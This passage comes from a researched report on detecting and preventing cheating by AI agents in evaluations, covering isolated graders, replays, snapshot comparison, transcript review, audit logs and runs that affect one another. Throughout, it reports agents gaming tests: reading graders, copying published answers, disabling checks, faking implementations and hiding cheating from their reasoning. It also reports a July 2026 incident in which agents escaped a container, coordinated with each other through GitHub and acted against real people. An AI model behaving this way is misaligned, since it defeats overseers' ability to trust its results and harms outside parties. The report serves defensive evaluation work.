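The scores were roughly between 0.6 and 0.8, so a gain of 0.093 is substantial. Almost all of it disappeared on unfamiliar cases, probably because the code revealed both how the scoring worked, which can help an agent write a better program, and the exact test cases, which only help it fit those cases. The single CORAL agent kept half of its gain, so it seems to have also learned something useful. Three runs per setting are too few to say much about the differences between systems.

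On a geometry problem with only one case to solve, exposure changed the score by less than 1%. The task was to fit that case, and there were no others to generalise to.

Ai and colleagues forbade agents to read the evaluator, put it in a separate service where the benchmark allowed, and blocked any tool call that would have opened its files. The code of a public benchmark can seldom stay secret, though, so it is safer to assume that the agent knows how the grading works and to hide only the answers.

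### A grader that holds the answers elsewhere

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, built a framework called SplitBench on that assumption. One of their examples asks an agent to extend a small scripting language so that a program can take every second letter of a text, turning "abcdef" into "ace". A conventional test file contains both the input and the expected answer, and it runs beside the agent's code. SplitBench keeps them apart:

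1. The agent works in its own environment. It can run any tests it likes there, but they don't count.
2. When the agent stops, SplitBench captures the files it changed, within the folders meant for its work. These files are the *candidate*. Running programs and altered system tools stay behind.
3. SplitBench copies the candidate onto a clean copy of the original environment.
4. A trusted program called the *Oracle*, which runs outside that environment, sends in the test inputs, such as "abcdef", without the answers. A small program called the *adapter* runs the candidate on them.
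5. The adapter returns whatever the candidate produced, without judging it.
6. SplitBench checks that the reply has the right form and size. A crash, a timeout or a malformed reply counts as a failure.
7. The Oracle compares the reply with the answers it holds and decides the verdict.

SplitBench treats everything in the evaluation environment as untrusted, including the adapter. If the candidate takes over the adapter and reports that all tests passed, the report has no effect, because the Oracle must receive "ace". The answer is not stored in the environment, and the candidate has no network connection to get it from elsewhere. The candidate could therefore rewrite everything within its reach without changing the verdict, whereas a locked evaluator works by protecting the grading code.

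Houlamy and colleagues used agents to convert 180 of 202 existing tasks, at a median cost of about $10 per task. These included 68 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 112 of the 113 in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. One agent rewrote the grading, and a second reviewed it by looking for ways to break it. The reviewer demanded changes to 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them.

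To see whether the converted tasks still measured the same thing, the researchers had two agents attempt them and graded the same files with the original grader and SplitBench's. The verdicts agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In twelve of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. In five, the tests had crashed and the original grader had counted them as passed. The last disagreement came from a program whose result varied with timing.

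The comparison left out five tasks that depended on something a copy of the files doesn't include, such as a running server. It also left out seven individual comparisons in which SplitBench had wrongly rejected the agent's files because they contained a kind of link that the conversion didn't accept. Most of the DeepSWE conversions still rely on the original test runner for regression tests, which check that old features keep working. An agent could forge those results, but not the results for the new feature.

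### Why a quarter of the worst-case attacks still passed

For a worst-case test, the researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict without solving the task. It had one attempt at each of the 180 tasks with a description of SplitBench, and one with the adapter's and the Oracle's code as well, but never the answers. The model's own safeguards stopped some of the attempts. SplitBench rejected 117 of the 139 completed attempts with limited knowledge (84%) and 126 of the 168 with full knowledge (75%). The other 42 full-knowledge attempts passed for these reasons:

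| Cause | Passes |
|---|---|
| The original tests accepted work that did not solve the task | 33 |
| The agent knew or found published answers | 5 |
| The agent faked the implementation | 3 |
| The conversion contained an error | 1 |
| SplitBench itself had a flaw | 0 |

Most of the passes came from tests that were too loose. One task asked for the number of tokens in a dataset, and its test only checked that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file. The attacker passed by submitting a file with every number below ten million, so hiding the correct answer would not have prevented this.

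In the faked implementations, the agent produced the right outputs without building what the task asked for. In one, it was supposed to add statistical functions to a software library, but it passed the calls to another library that already had those functions. The Oracle receives only the candidate's output and has no access to how the candidate produced it.

The conversion error was a comment in the Oracle's code that stated the expected answer. The reviewing agent had missed it, which is a good reason to have a person read any grader that an agent writes.

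The zero in the last row comes from a limited test. The attacker had only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge, and its instructions ruled out escaping the container or attacking the network controls, which the researchers reviewed separately. In a different set of trials, the converting agents wrote 429 attacks on their own tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of these attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. But SplitBench admitted a conversion only if the converted task rejected these attacks, so the 230 is more informative than the zero.

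### When the agent is the tester

All of these designs protect a grader from an agent trying to pass a test. At the booking service, the agent is the tester, and the evaluators need to protect the service as well as the grader. They can rearrange the same parts so that the agent does all its testing on a copy of the service and cannot reach the original or the grader.

The grader should receive a list of what the agent did in the copy, rather than the agent's opinion of how the test went. Suppose the harness records every request the agent sends while trying to book a room with an expired card. Afterwards, the harness starts an untouched copy of the service, creates the same customer with a script, and sends the same requests again. The grader then compares that copy's bookings database with an answer the agent has never seen. This produces a *reference score*, which is recomputed outside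 the agent's reach from untouched code and data.

In the original example, the agent changed a setting in 30 hard runs, and 27 of them passed. A replay would show how many of those bookings succeed with the setting that customers get. If only 10 do, the service's pass rate on these runs is about 33%, rather than the 90% measured with the agent's change.

A replay can also fail for reasons unrelated to any change the agent made. For example, a login token may expire, or the service may assign a new booking number while the next request still uses the old one. The evaluators should therefore first replay some runs in which the agent changed nothing. If 5% of those give a different result, a few failures among the other replays are only weak evidence that the agent altered the system. If replay can't be made to work, they can run the test again with an agent that can use the service but not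 configure it.

Some tests need judgment, which an agent can supply without deciding the score. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), language models propose what to check, run the checks and review the evidence, but an ordinary program applies the rules and computes every verdict. The harness saves the environment's state before any checking begins. At the booking service, an agent could suggest checking whether the customer got a confirmation email, and a fixed program could look for the email. The agent may still suggest useless checks, so someone has to decide in advance which checks are required.

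### Passing changes through a gate

When the agent proposes a repair to the service or the test, a separate process can apply it as a patch to a clean copy. Ai and colleagues did this with OR-Tools, an optimisation package with about 680,000 lines of code. Their agent could explore and edit the project widely, but it submitted each proposal as a patch to the unmodified source, and the evaluator scored the patched version on a fixed set of problems.

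A patch to the grader needs stricter checks because it changes what later scores mean. Zeng and colleagues apply three checks to each grader patch. A reviewer rejects patches that weaken a test without an adequate replacement. The patched grader must accept a collection of saved honest solutions. Finally, an agent that has seen neither the solution nor the grader must solve the task from the original instructions.

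They also tried a single round of repairs with and without these checks. With the checks, honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 passed 93.8% of the time, and attacks by an agent that had read the grader succeeded 83.3% of the time. Without the checks, attacks succeeded less often, at 72.5%, but only 83.0% of honest attempts passed. The unchecked repairs made the grader harder to fool partly by making it wrongly reject some honest attempts.

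A test agent's repairs are more likely to go wrong in the other direction, as in Lee's study, where they made the tests too easy to pass. The gate for a test agent therefore needs saved failures as well as saved successes. Before admitting a converted task, Houlamy and colleagues checked that the new grader accepted the reference solution, rejected an attempt that changed nothing, and gave the same verdict as the old grader on several plausible but wrong solutions. The booking company could keep 20 known good bookings and 20 known bad ones, and refuse any change that makes the date check misjudge one of them.

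### What isolation cannot repair

Isolation prevents an agent from changing a test, but it doesn't make a weak test better. The attacks on SplitBench exposed weak tests in at least 34 of the 180 tasks. Zheng and colleagues found that none of their isolation measures reduced two kinds of problem: tests that checked the wrong thing, and graders that treated a crash or a missing result as a pass. Evaluators have to fix both in the grader's rules.

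An agent can also misuse a service it has permission to reach. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, an agent had to work out which customer records referred to the same person. It found the answers in a public repository, downloaded them and put them into the required format. Another agent did the work honestly, and both got full marks. SplitBench can limit which websites an agent reaches, but not what it does there. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents likewise had permission to use the package store where they set up their message board.

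The isolation can fail. Houlamy and colleagues assume that containers will keep agents in, yet they note that agents in the July incident escaped one through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. A virtual machine would be a stronger barrier, but it would not have stopped most of the documented attacks on graders, because those used access that the benchmark had granted.

Some systems are also hard to copy. SplitBench deliberately excluded 14 Terminal-Bench tasks. Five needed special privileges or system folders, three had a running program as their result, two had results that did not fit into any defined folder, and four set a speed target. An evaluation that captures files and runs them elsewhere cannot handle these tasks, and test agents will often encounter such systems.

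The booking company can copy its own service but not the payment service it relies on. It could use a stand-in that always answers correctly, but that would not show what happens when the real payment service is slow or refuses a card. If the booking company tests against the real one, it should give the agent an account with a low spending limit and no permission to change settings. It can then compare the agent's results with the payment company's own list of charges, which the agent cannot edit. That list covers only payments, so it would not show a change that affected which room the customer got.

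## How are changes detected and what must the log record?

The booking company can find changes that a list of payments would not show by comparing the service before and after each run, recomputing the scores, planting tasks whose results it already knows, or reading what the agent did. Each method misses changes that another would find.

### Comparing snapshots

Before each run, the harness saves a snapshot of the booking service, with a hash of every file, the value of every setting and the contents of the database. It saves another after the run, and a script lists the differences. The evaluators cross off the changes the test plan allows, such as new test customers. If the agent changed a setting in 30 runs and left it changed, the setting will appear in 30 lists, whatever the agent wrote in its report.

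Like matching hashes, matching snapshots don't rule out a change that the agent later reversed. More frequent snapshots leave less time for this but can't prevent it. Snapshots also omit whatever the evaluators didn't think to save, such as the memory of a running program. They can't show that an agent read the answers, because reading the answers doesn't change them. A busy service constantly alters its own caches and timestamps, so one changed setting may be hard to find among thousands of harmless differences.

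### Comparing scores

Comparing the reported score with a reference score shows whether a change mattered. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, express the inflation as a gap:

*G* = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

Five cases had a usable comparison, with gaps from 0.447 to 1.00. In the worst of these, a benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission. In another, a program had to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others, but the dataset happened to list causes before their effects. A program that exploited this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 for one that didn't.

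A reference score does not help if the test that produces it has the same flaw as the original. Shao and colleagues describe a speed test that used the same inputs for warm-up and measurement. The agent's program stored its answers during the warm-up and then looked them up in about 0.009 milliseconds, and an untouched copy of the test would have given the same time.

Evaluators should also compare scores run by run, since gains and losses can cancel out in the total. This method cannot detect a change that affects no score, such as a deleted log line.

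### Planting tasks with known results

The company could break the service in ten known ways and mix ten tasks that should therefore fail among the other 200. If one of them passes, the agent may have repaired the service or loosened a check. Tasks that should pass are also useful, because a failure suggests that the agent or the harness broke something. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents in software whose data changes during a task, included such controls. Its rules stopped a group of runs if a control did not give the expected result.

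If an agent tampers with a share *p* of tasks like the planted ones, and does so independently each time, then *k* planted tasks will catch it at least once with this probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Ten planted tasks have a 97% chance of exposing an agent that tampers with 30% of such tasks, but only about a 10% chance of exposing one that tampers with 1%. Planted tasks also don't identify which of the other runs are contaminated, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises a task as planted.

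### How CAISI reviews transcripts

According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a transcript contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. It can therefore reveal a temporary change, or an answer that the agent read without changing anything.

CAISI, the US government centre, had too many old transcripts to read by hand, so it built a tool in which three language models review each one. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains what the reviewers receive:

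- a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore, and a category for anything else
- the full transcript
- the original score and the intended solution

For any suspected cheating, each reviewer gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification, and the numbers of the relevant messages. The tool averages the scores, and CAISI counted an average of 5 or more as a detection. Reviewers separately mark whether the cheating led directly to a successful solution.

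Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the work for CAISI, define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. They report these shares of transcripts in which cheating produced a successful solution:

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles with a hidden string to find | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
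| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code so that the tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the target server without using the specified flaw | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o sent the server an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted that as a successful attack. The CVE-Bench figure comes from only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. The figure therefore reflects those tasks as much as the models, which all date from 2025 or earlier.

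Attempts were much more common than successes. All 14 models in CAISI's chart of Cybench guesses tried to guess at least one hidden string, and none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents edited the tests, but the harness restored the test files before grading. Because the edits did not affect the scores, comparing scores could not have revealed them.

### What the human reviewers did

CAISI had people confirm every successful case of cheating it reported. This removes false alarms but misses any cheating the tool didn't flag, so the percentages are lower bounds. CAISI doesn't mention having people confirm the failed attempts, so those figures are less certain.

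CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewer models that flag, for example, every internet search. People then check the flagged cases, refine the rules, and save their judgments for testing later versions. Cases where the reviewers disagree are especially useful because they often expose an unclear rule. CAISI also got better results after it gave the reviewers the intended solutions. It suggests distributing solutions in machine-readable form, perhaps only on request so that they don't leak to the agents.

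Some false alarms came from CAISI's own instructions. Its old CVE-Bench prompt told agents not to look up more about the vulnerability, though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code. The new prompt allows the download, forbids looking up analyses of the vulnerability, and states that crashing the server in some other way counts as a failure. The tool raised fewer false alarms with prompts like this one.

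CAISI now runs coding tests offline and lets agents in hacking tests install packages and visit approved sites. Evaluators can discard rule-breaking runs by hand when they are rare, but CAISI suggests an automatic check that marks them as failures when they are common. It also recommends that evaluators publish transcripts, or at least their settings and review methods. CAISI learned only by reading other evaluators' transcripts that it had been giving agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified while others had not. It has since contributed to joint guidance with AISI on building and testing such tools, as CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes.

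### How often are the reviewers wrong?

Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are contaminated, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the clean runs. It catches 45 contaminated runs, misses 5, and flags 19 of the 950 clean ones. About 30% of its 64 flags are therefore wrong, even though it flags only 2% of clean runs, because there are 19 times as many clean runs as contaminated ones.

If the evaluators know the detector's error rates, they can work back from the number of flags to the number of contaminated runs:

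contaminated share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 5%. This is an estimate for the whole set, and the evaluators still have to check which flags are right.

Real detectors tend to do worse. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models with human graders on problems that included an agent getting access to information that let it skip the intended work. In one transcript, an agent was supposed to run three scripts and read the labels off the resulting plot, but it found the labels in the plotting code and never ran the scripts. The table applies the measured error rates for this problem to the same 1,000 runs.

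| Detector | Flagged | Really contaminated | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented one above | 64 | 45 (70%) | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 35 (19%) | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 | 21 (31%) | 29 |
| Flagged by either model | 228 | 38 (16%) | 12 |
| Average of both ratings, rounded down | 58 | 20 (34%) | 30 |

Accepting a flag from either model finds the most contamination but creates the most work for human reviewers. Error rates varied widely between benchmarks. The scanners flagged nearly every CVE-Bench transcript, probably because agents in that test are supposed to look for things they shouldn't have. The human labels are also imperfect, because the graders could see the scanners' output when they judged the test transcripts, and Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that people may have missed problems too.

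Shao and colleagues built a stricter detector called HackDetect. It requires a language model to cite evidence that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. Software then checks that the cited log entries and files exist, in case the model invented them. HackDetect does not flag an agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use it. At the booking company, opening the file would still count as a deviation, so evaluators who adopt this method should keep a separate list of such events.

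On 53 transcripts that people had labelled, HackDetect caught 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied a published solution, and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 clean ones. The other three were outside its scope. So 94% of its flags were right, but mostly because copying was so common in the sample. If only 5% of runs involved copying, fewer than one flag in five would be right at the same error rates. Twelve clean transcripts are too few to establish the false-flag rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%.

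Reviewers must read many transcripts to establish that a problem is rare. If 5% of transcripts contain a problem and a human reviewer catches 80% of them, each transcript has a 4% chance of revealing one. A reviewer who reads 75 transcripts and finds nothing can rule out a rate of 5% or more with about 95% confidence, since 0.96⁷⁵ is roughly 0.05. For a scanner that catches only half of the problems, Mohl and colleagues estimate that about 120 transcripts are needed.

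The booking company should therefore also check some unflagged runs. In the invented example, 5 of the 936 unflagged runs are contaminated. If someone carefully reads 100 of the 936 and finds no contamination, almost 30 unflagged runs could still be contaminated.

### What a transcript leaves out

Reviewers can't rely on agents to explain themselves. AISI, which reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations, tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the AISI report that CyberScoop quotes, every model tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The models also did not reliably admit it when asked. A reviewer who searches an agent's prose for signs of cheating will miss such cases, so the commands the agent ran are better evidence.

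A transcript can also be incomplete or false, as some were in July 2026. The audit agent in *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) therefore also reads the scoring system's logs and looks for signs that the tested agent stopped or restarted the scoring. Network records can help too. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, this led to the discovery that agents had been acting against real people and organisations.

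### Testing the checks on corrupted records

Few evaluators test whether their own checks work. Kadu and colleagues did for EnvOS, whose records must show events in the right order. In one task, an agent sees the location of a clinic appointment, the location changes, and the agent then makes a booking. If the location changed before the agent saw the old one, the run doesn't test what it was meant to, even if the booking is correct.

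The researchers used language models to design corrupted copies of real records and unusual but valid ones, then ran the checks on both. They kept the results of the first run and did not repair the checks afterwards.

| Who designed the records | Corruptions caught | Accepted as clean | No verdict | Valid records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6, with access to the code | 14 of 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 of 10 |
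| GPT-6, from the rules and a description of the files | 24 of 26 | 0 | 2 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the rules and sample records | 25 of 39 | 12 | 2 | 3 of 16 |

In the first row, a corruption counts as caught only if the checks flagged it under both the written rules and the slightly different rules in the code. Four got through. Two of them lacked evidence that the agent had received information it was supposed to get. In another, the booking came before the change. In the last, someone had cut steps from the list of the agent's actions.

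The software accepted the shortened list because it examined only the remaining steps and never compared the list with the saved states to find missing ones. The checks also missed this kind of corruption in further tests that Kadu and colleagues wrote themselves.

The third set is the hardest to interpret. Gemini designed the cases and wrote the program that created them, so the researchers had the least influence over this set. But they dispute 19 of its 56 expected verdicts, some of them for records identical to the originals. Without the disputed cases, the checks caught 25 of 29 corruptions, accepted two as clean, gave no verdict on two, and rejected no valid records. In both corruptions that were accepted, two copies of the same fact differed and the software didn't compare them. The researchers deserve credit for keeping the disputed cases in the headline figures, since dropping them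 would have made EnvOS look much better.

One part of EnvOS rejected none of the 18 corruptions in the first set. It reread the raw records but kept the verdicts already stored with them, so it repeated the old conclusion every time. A check meant to catch tampering has to recompute the verdict from the raw evidence.

A longer set of checks wasn't always better than a short one. Of 19 corrupted insurance records, the full system excluded 16 from the results and a simple 108-line script excluded 6. But only the script detected a duplicate approval request, because it required exactly one request while the full system required at least one.

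### What each log entry should contain

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets out when the FDA, the US drug regulator, considers electronic records trustworthy, as eCFR's *Scope* explains. Under eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, organisations must keep an *audit trail*, a secure, computer-generated history that records the time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide what was there before. The organisation must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself and show it to the FDA on request. It must also have checks to ensure that only authorised people can alter a record.

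Regulators and laboratories also use five criteria with the acronym ALCOA:

| Criterion | In a laboratory | For a test agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who made each entry | Every action has the identity of one agent and one run, never a shared account |
| Legible | Others can read and understand it | Reviewers can read the entry without the agent's help |
| Contemporaneous | People write things down as they happen | The harness logs each action when it happens, not from a summary at the end |
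| Original | The first recording survives, or a verified copy | Evaluators keep the raw commands and outputs |
| Accurate | The record matches what happened | The log contains the command that ran, even if the agent reported another |

Together, these rules suggest that the log should record six things for every action that changes something. The entries below are for the booking agent's change to a setting.

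| Field | Example | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Test agent 3, with its exact model version, in run 147 | Attributable |
| With what permission | Administrator account; the test plan allows no changes to settings | Part 11's authority checks |
| On what object | The payment time limit in the booking service | The audit trail of changes |
| State before and after | 5 seconds; 60 seconds | The rule against hiding earlier information |
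| Time | 14:02:31, from the harness's clock | Time-stamping; contemporaneous |
| Stated reason | "Payments were timing out" | US rules for laboratory studies, which require a reason for each change to recorded data |

The permission field should record both what the computer let the agent do and what the test plan allowed. In this example they differ, so a script can flag the change at once. The reason has to come from the agent and is only its own account, but it is still useful because a reviewer can check whether payments really were timing out. An entry should also note any effect that will outlast the run.

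In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) would also log what the grader received, the rules it applied and its decision. Without these, someone who finds a wrong score can't tell whether the agent, the grader or the grading rules caused it. The log also needs the full instructions, which can be hard to reconstruct later because they may be spread across the benchmark, the agent's software and the model provider's settings.

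### How chained hashes expose an edit

An *append-only* log accepts new entries but does not let users change or delete old ones. An administrator may still be able to do so, but chaining the entries together with hashes makes such changes visible. Suppose the log has three entries, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original hash | Hash after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
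| 1. Agent creates a test customer | a41f | a41f |
| 2. Agent changes the time limit from 5 to 60 seconds | 77c2 | 3d58 |
| 3. Agent submits a booking | e90b | b116 |

1. The logging program computes a hash of entry 1, which is a41f.
2. It joins entry 2 to a41f and computes a hash of both together, which is 77c2.
3. It joins entry 3 to 77c2 and gets e90b. This last hash therefore depends on all three entries.
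4. It sends e90b to someone outside the company's control, who keeps it.
5. An auditor later recomputes every hash from the entries and compares the last one with the outside copy.

If someone changes entry 2 to "Agent reads the time limit", its recomputed hash is 3d58, which doesn't match the stored 77c2. A careful forger would replace that hash and all the later ones to make the log consistent again. But the log would then end in b116, which doesn't match the e90b that the outsider has.

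The outside copy is essential because anyone who controls both a log and all its hashes can change the log and recompute the hashes to match. Kadu and colleagues did this when they corrupted their records, so that no check could detect the corruption just by finding a mismatched hash. If the program sends out the latest hash every ten minutes, a forger can still rewrite or remove anything logged since the last one was sent.

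A hash chain shows only that the entries haven't changed since the outsider received the hash. If the agent changes the time limit but the action is logged as "Agent restarts the service", the program will still compute a valid hash, and the chain will protect the false entry from correction just as it protects true entries from changes.

Checking the hashes doesn't detect a change that was never logged. If the agent changes the time limit through a route that the harness doesn't monitor, the logging program never receives a record of the change. It links the booking entry directly to the entry for creating the customer, and every hash is correct. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the program numbers only the entries it receives.

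To find false and missing entries, evaluators have to compare the log with records from a separate source, because an agent that can edit both can make them agree. If the snapshots show that the time limit went from 5 to 60 seconds and no entry accounts for the change, the log is wrong or incomplete. Evaluators can make the same comparison with network records or the payment company's list of charges.

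### Who should hold the log

The harness should write everything in the log except the agent's stated reasons. It should record each command at the point where it runs, and have permission to add entries but not to alter or delete them. The log should be on a separate machine, managed by an administrator who neither runs the tests nor maintains the booking service.

This protects the log from the agent but not from the company, which may also want a high pass rate. If customers or a regulator will rely on the result, someone outside the company should hold the latest hash and preferably a full copy of the log. A hash can reveal a change but can't restore what was lost. For example, Kadu and colleagues have only the hash of one early list of their study's files, so they could recognise the list if they found it but can't reconstruct it.

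The agent shouldn't be able to read the log either, because a complete log contains the grader's rules, earlier attempts and perhaps the right answers.

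## Can one run change the result of another?

Earlier attempts can affect a later run even if the agent never sees the log, because changes an agent makes to the booking service or its dependencies may remain after the run ends.

### How a change outlives its run

Some changes take effect only after the run is over. When the agent cancels a booking, the service may accept the request at once but queue the refund and pay it a minute later. If the harness starts another run within that minute, the refund arrives during that run. Background programs the agent started can also keep running after the agent stops.

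Other changes happen immediately and last into later runs. The service may cache a price, so the next run gets an outdated price. An administrator account created in one run still works in the next. If the agent publishes a file on an outside website, the file remains there even if the company wipes all its own machines.

One run can change the result of another even if the agent makes only permitted changes. For example, if an agent correctly books the last room in a test hotel, the next run can't book one.

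Casheekar and Tangirala distinguish two conditions that evaluators often treat as one cleanup problem. *Outcome finality* holds when no later event can change the reported result. *Cross-unit separation* holds when no run can change another run's relevant starting conditions or outcome. A "unit" is whatever the evaluators count as one observation, usually a run.

Getting a final result and isolating runs from each other are separate conditions. If the harness waits for the refund to go through, the result is final, but the next run may still use the account that received the money. Giving every run its own copy of the service protects the next run, but the evaluators may still not know whether the refund went through.

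Whether a result is final also depends on what the evaluators claim. The claim "The website showed a confirmation" is settled when the agent stops, a moment that Casheekar and Tangirala call the *endpoint*, but "The hotel had the booking within 24 hours" may still be undecided then. A test plan that only requires the booking to "succeed" doesn't specify which of these the company is measuring.

### A replay with fixed actions

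Casheekar and Tangirala tested how much these choices matter by varying when the harness scored a run and whether runs shared the service's data. Instead of running a model, they replayed a fixed list of tool calls in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that use tools. A small local service accepted each request to change a value and made the change after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. They ran 50 trials at each delay and kept the schedule of delays the same across setups.

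They first scored the same request in three ways:

| When the harness scored the run | Successes with no delay | Successes with a delay |
|---|---|---|
| At the endpoint | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 |
| After the change had finished | 50 of 50 | 150 of 150 |
| After cancelling any pending change and confirming the cancellation | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 |

Every delayed change would have gone through, so the endpoint score was wrong in all 150 cases as a measure of whether the change eventually succeeded. The last row has the same numbers as the first, but its failures are real because the harness cancelled the pending changes, which altered the outcome. In a control where each change finished before the tool replied, endpoint and final scores agreed in all 600 trials.

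The second experiment used pairs of runs. Run A requested a change, and run B then started with fresh task data. B passed if the service still held B's starting value when the harness scored it. When the two runs shared the service's data, A's change overwrote B's value in 150 of 200 pairs, which were all the pairs where the change was delayed. In the other 50, A's change took effect before B's set-up and was overwritten by it, so B passed.

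Casheekar and Tangirala then tried two remedies. The first stored each run's value under a different name. The second made the harness wait for A's change to finish, restore the starting value and check it before B began. They tested each remedy on 200 pairs, and no pairs were affected. The effect also disappeared when A made no request or ran after B.

These conditions were constructed, so the counts do not estimate how often real evaluations have the problem. Three quarters of the pairs were affected because three of the four delays were longer than zero. With one such delay out of four, the figure would have been 50 of 200. The more useful result is that the harness has to wait for A's pending change to arrive before it resets the service. Otherwise, the change arrives afterwards and undoes the reset.

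### What ten benchmarks document

Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the papers and official documentation of ten agent benchmarks, to see whether a reader could judge either condition.

| What a reader would need to know | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the benchmark resets or deliberately keeps | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| What happens to unfinished operations | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
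| Why runs count as separate | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The two benchmarks marked "not applicable" use simulated tools that complete each change before replying. The documentation for the other eight doesn't fully cover what happens to unfinished work. RE-Bench, for example, lets agents run long computations for machine learning research tasks, but its documentation doesn't describe what happens to programs still running when the time is up. OSWorld restores a virtual machine before each task, but its documentation doesn't cover services outside that machine.

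A benchmark may handle all this well without documenting it, and only one person did the classifying. Casheekar and Tangirala also chose the ten benchmarks to cover many ways that effects can outlast a run, so the counts are weak evidence about benchmarks in general.

### A record of what is still open

An ordinary log may show that the agent requested a refund but not whether anyone paid it. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore propose an *open-effects record*. The evaluators add an entry whenever an action starts something that could finish later, or creates something that another run could reach. An entry for the refund might look like this:

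| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run and task | Run 147, cancel a booking |
| What started the effect | The cancellation request at step 12, at 14:05:10 |
| What it concerns and who controls it | A refund to test customer 88, controlled by the payment company |
| How to look it up | Refund number 3021 |
| Status at the endpoint | Pending |
| What could still happen | Payment or rejection within 24 hours |
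| Which runs could encounter it | Any run that uses customer 88 |
| Latest check | Paid, according to the payment company's list the next morning |
| Treatment in the analysis | Effect closed; no other run used customer 88 |

The refund number matters most because it lets the evaluators check the refund with the payment company instead of relying on the agent's report. The status field also has separate values for "cancellation requested" and "cancelled", since a service can accept a cancellation request and still make the payment.

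An empty record doesn't prove that nothing is open, so evaluators should check both the record and the log against the state of the system. Casheekar and Tangirala illustrate the record with an entry from their own replay. How well it would work in a large evaluation is still unknown.

### Agents that found what others had left

In a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), runs in a real evaluation affected each other. AISI tested seven models on hacking challenges in 122 runs. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, but AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. One agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind, which later agents found and used.

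Restoring the virtual machines would not have removed what the agent had left on GitHub, so AISI had to work with GitHub to delete it.

The link between the runs also makes it hard to estimate how often the behaviour occurs. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. One of these runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. But AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If several of the nine runs built on what that agent had left, there were fewer than nine separate decisions to take unsanctioned actions, and the interval is too narrow. AISI doesn't claim to know how likely the behaviour is under other conditions.

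Anthropic found a less dramatic case in BrowseComp, a benchmark in which agents look for facts that are hard to find on the web. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a commentary on the finding, attributes it to some commercial websites that create a lasting public page for every search a visitor makes. Agents working on BrowseComp questions searched these sites, and their queries became pages that search engines could list. Later agents with the same question tended to make similar searches and came across the pages. One agent correctly worked out that other AI agents had been working on the same question.

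These agents were only searching, which was their task. The effect on their scores is unclear. The pages may not contain the answer, but a later agent can learn from them how an earlier one broke up the question or what it suspected. This could save the later agent time or lead it to repeat a wrong guess. The later agent could also realize from the pages that it is being tested.

The problem may grow, because each evaluation adds pages. Anthropic found that blocking particular addresses was not enough. The commentary suggests searching such sites for a benchmark's questions before each evaluation to learn how many traces already exist, or sending agents' searches through an environment that cannot write to the public web. A saved copy of the web would also work, but the benchmark would then measure how well agents search an old copy.

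### How much information do linked runs contain?

When runs affect each other, 200 runs contain less information than 200 independent ones. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate. For groups of equal size it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

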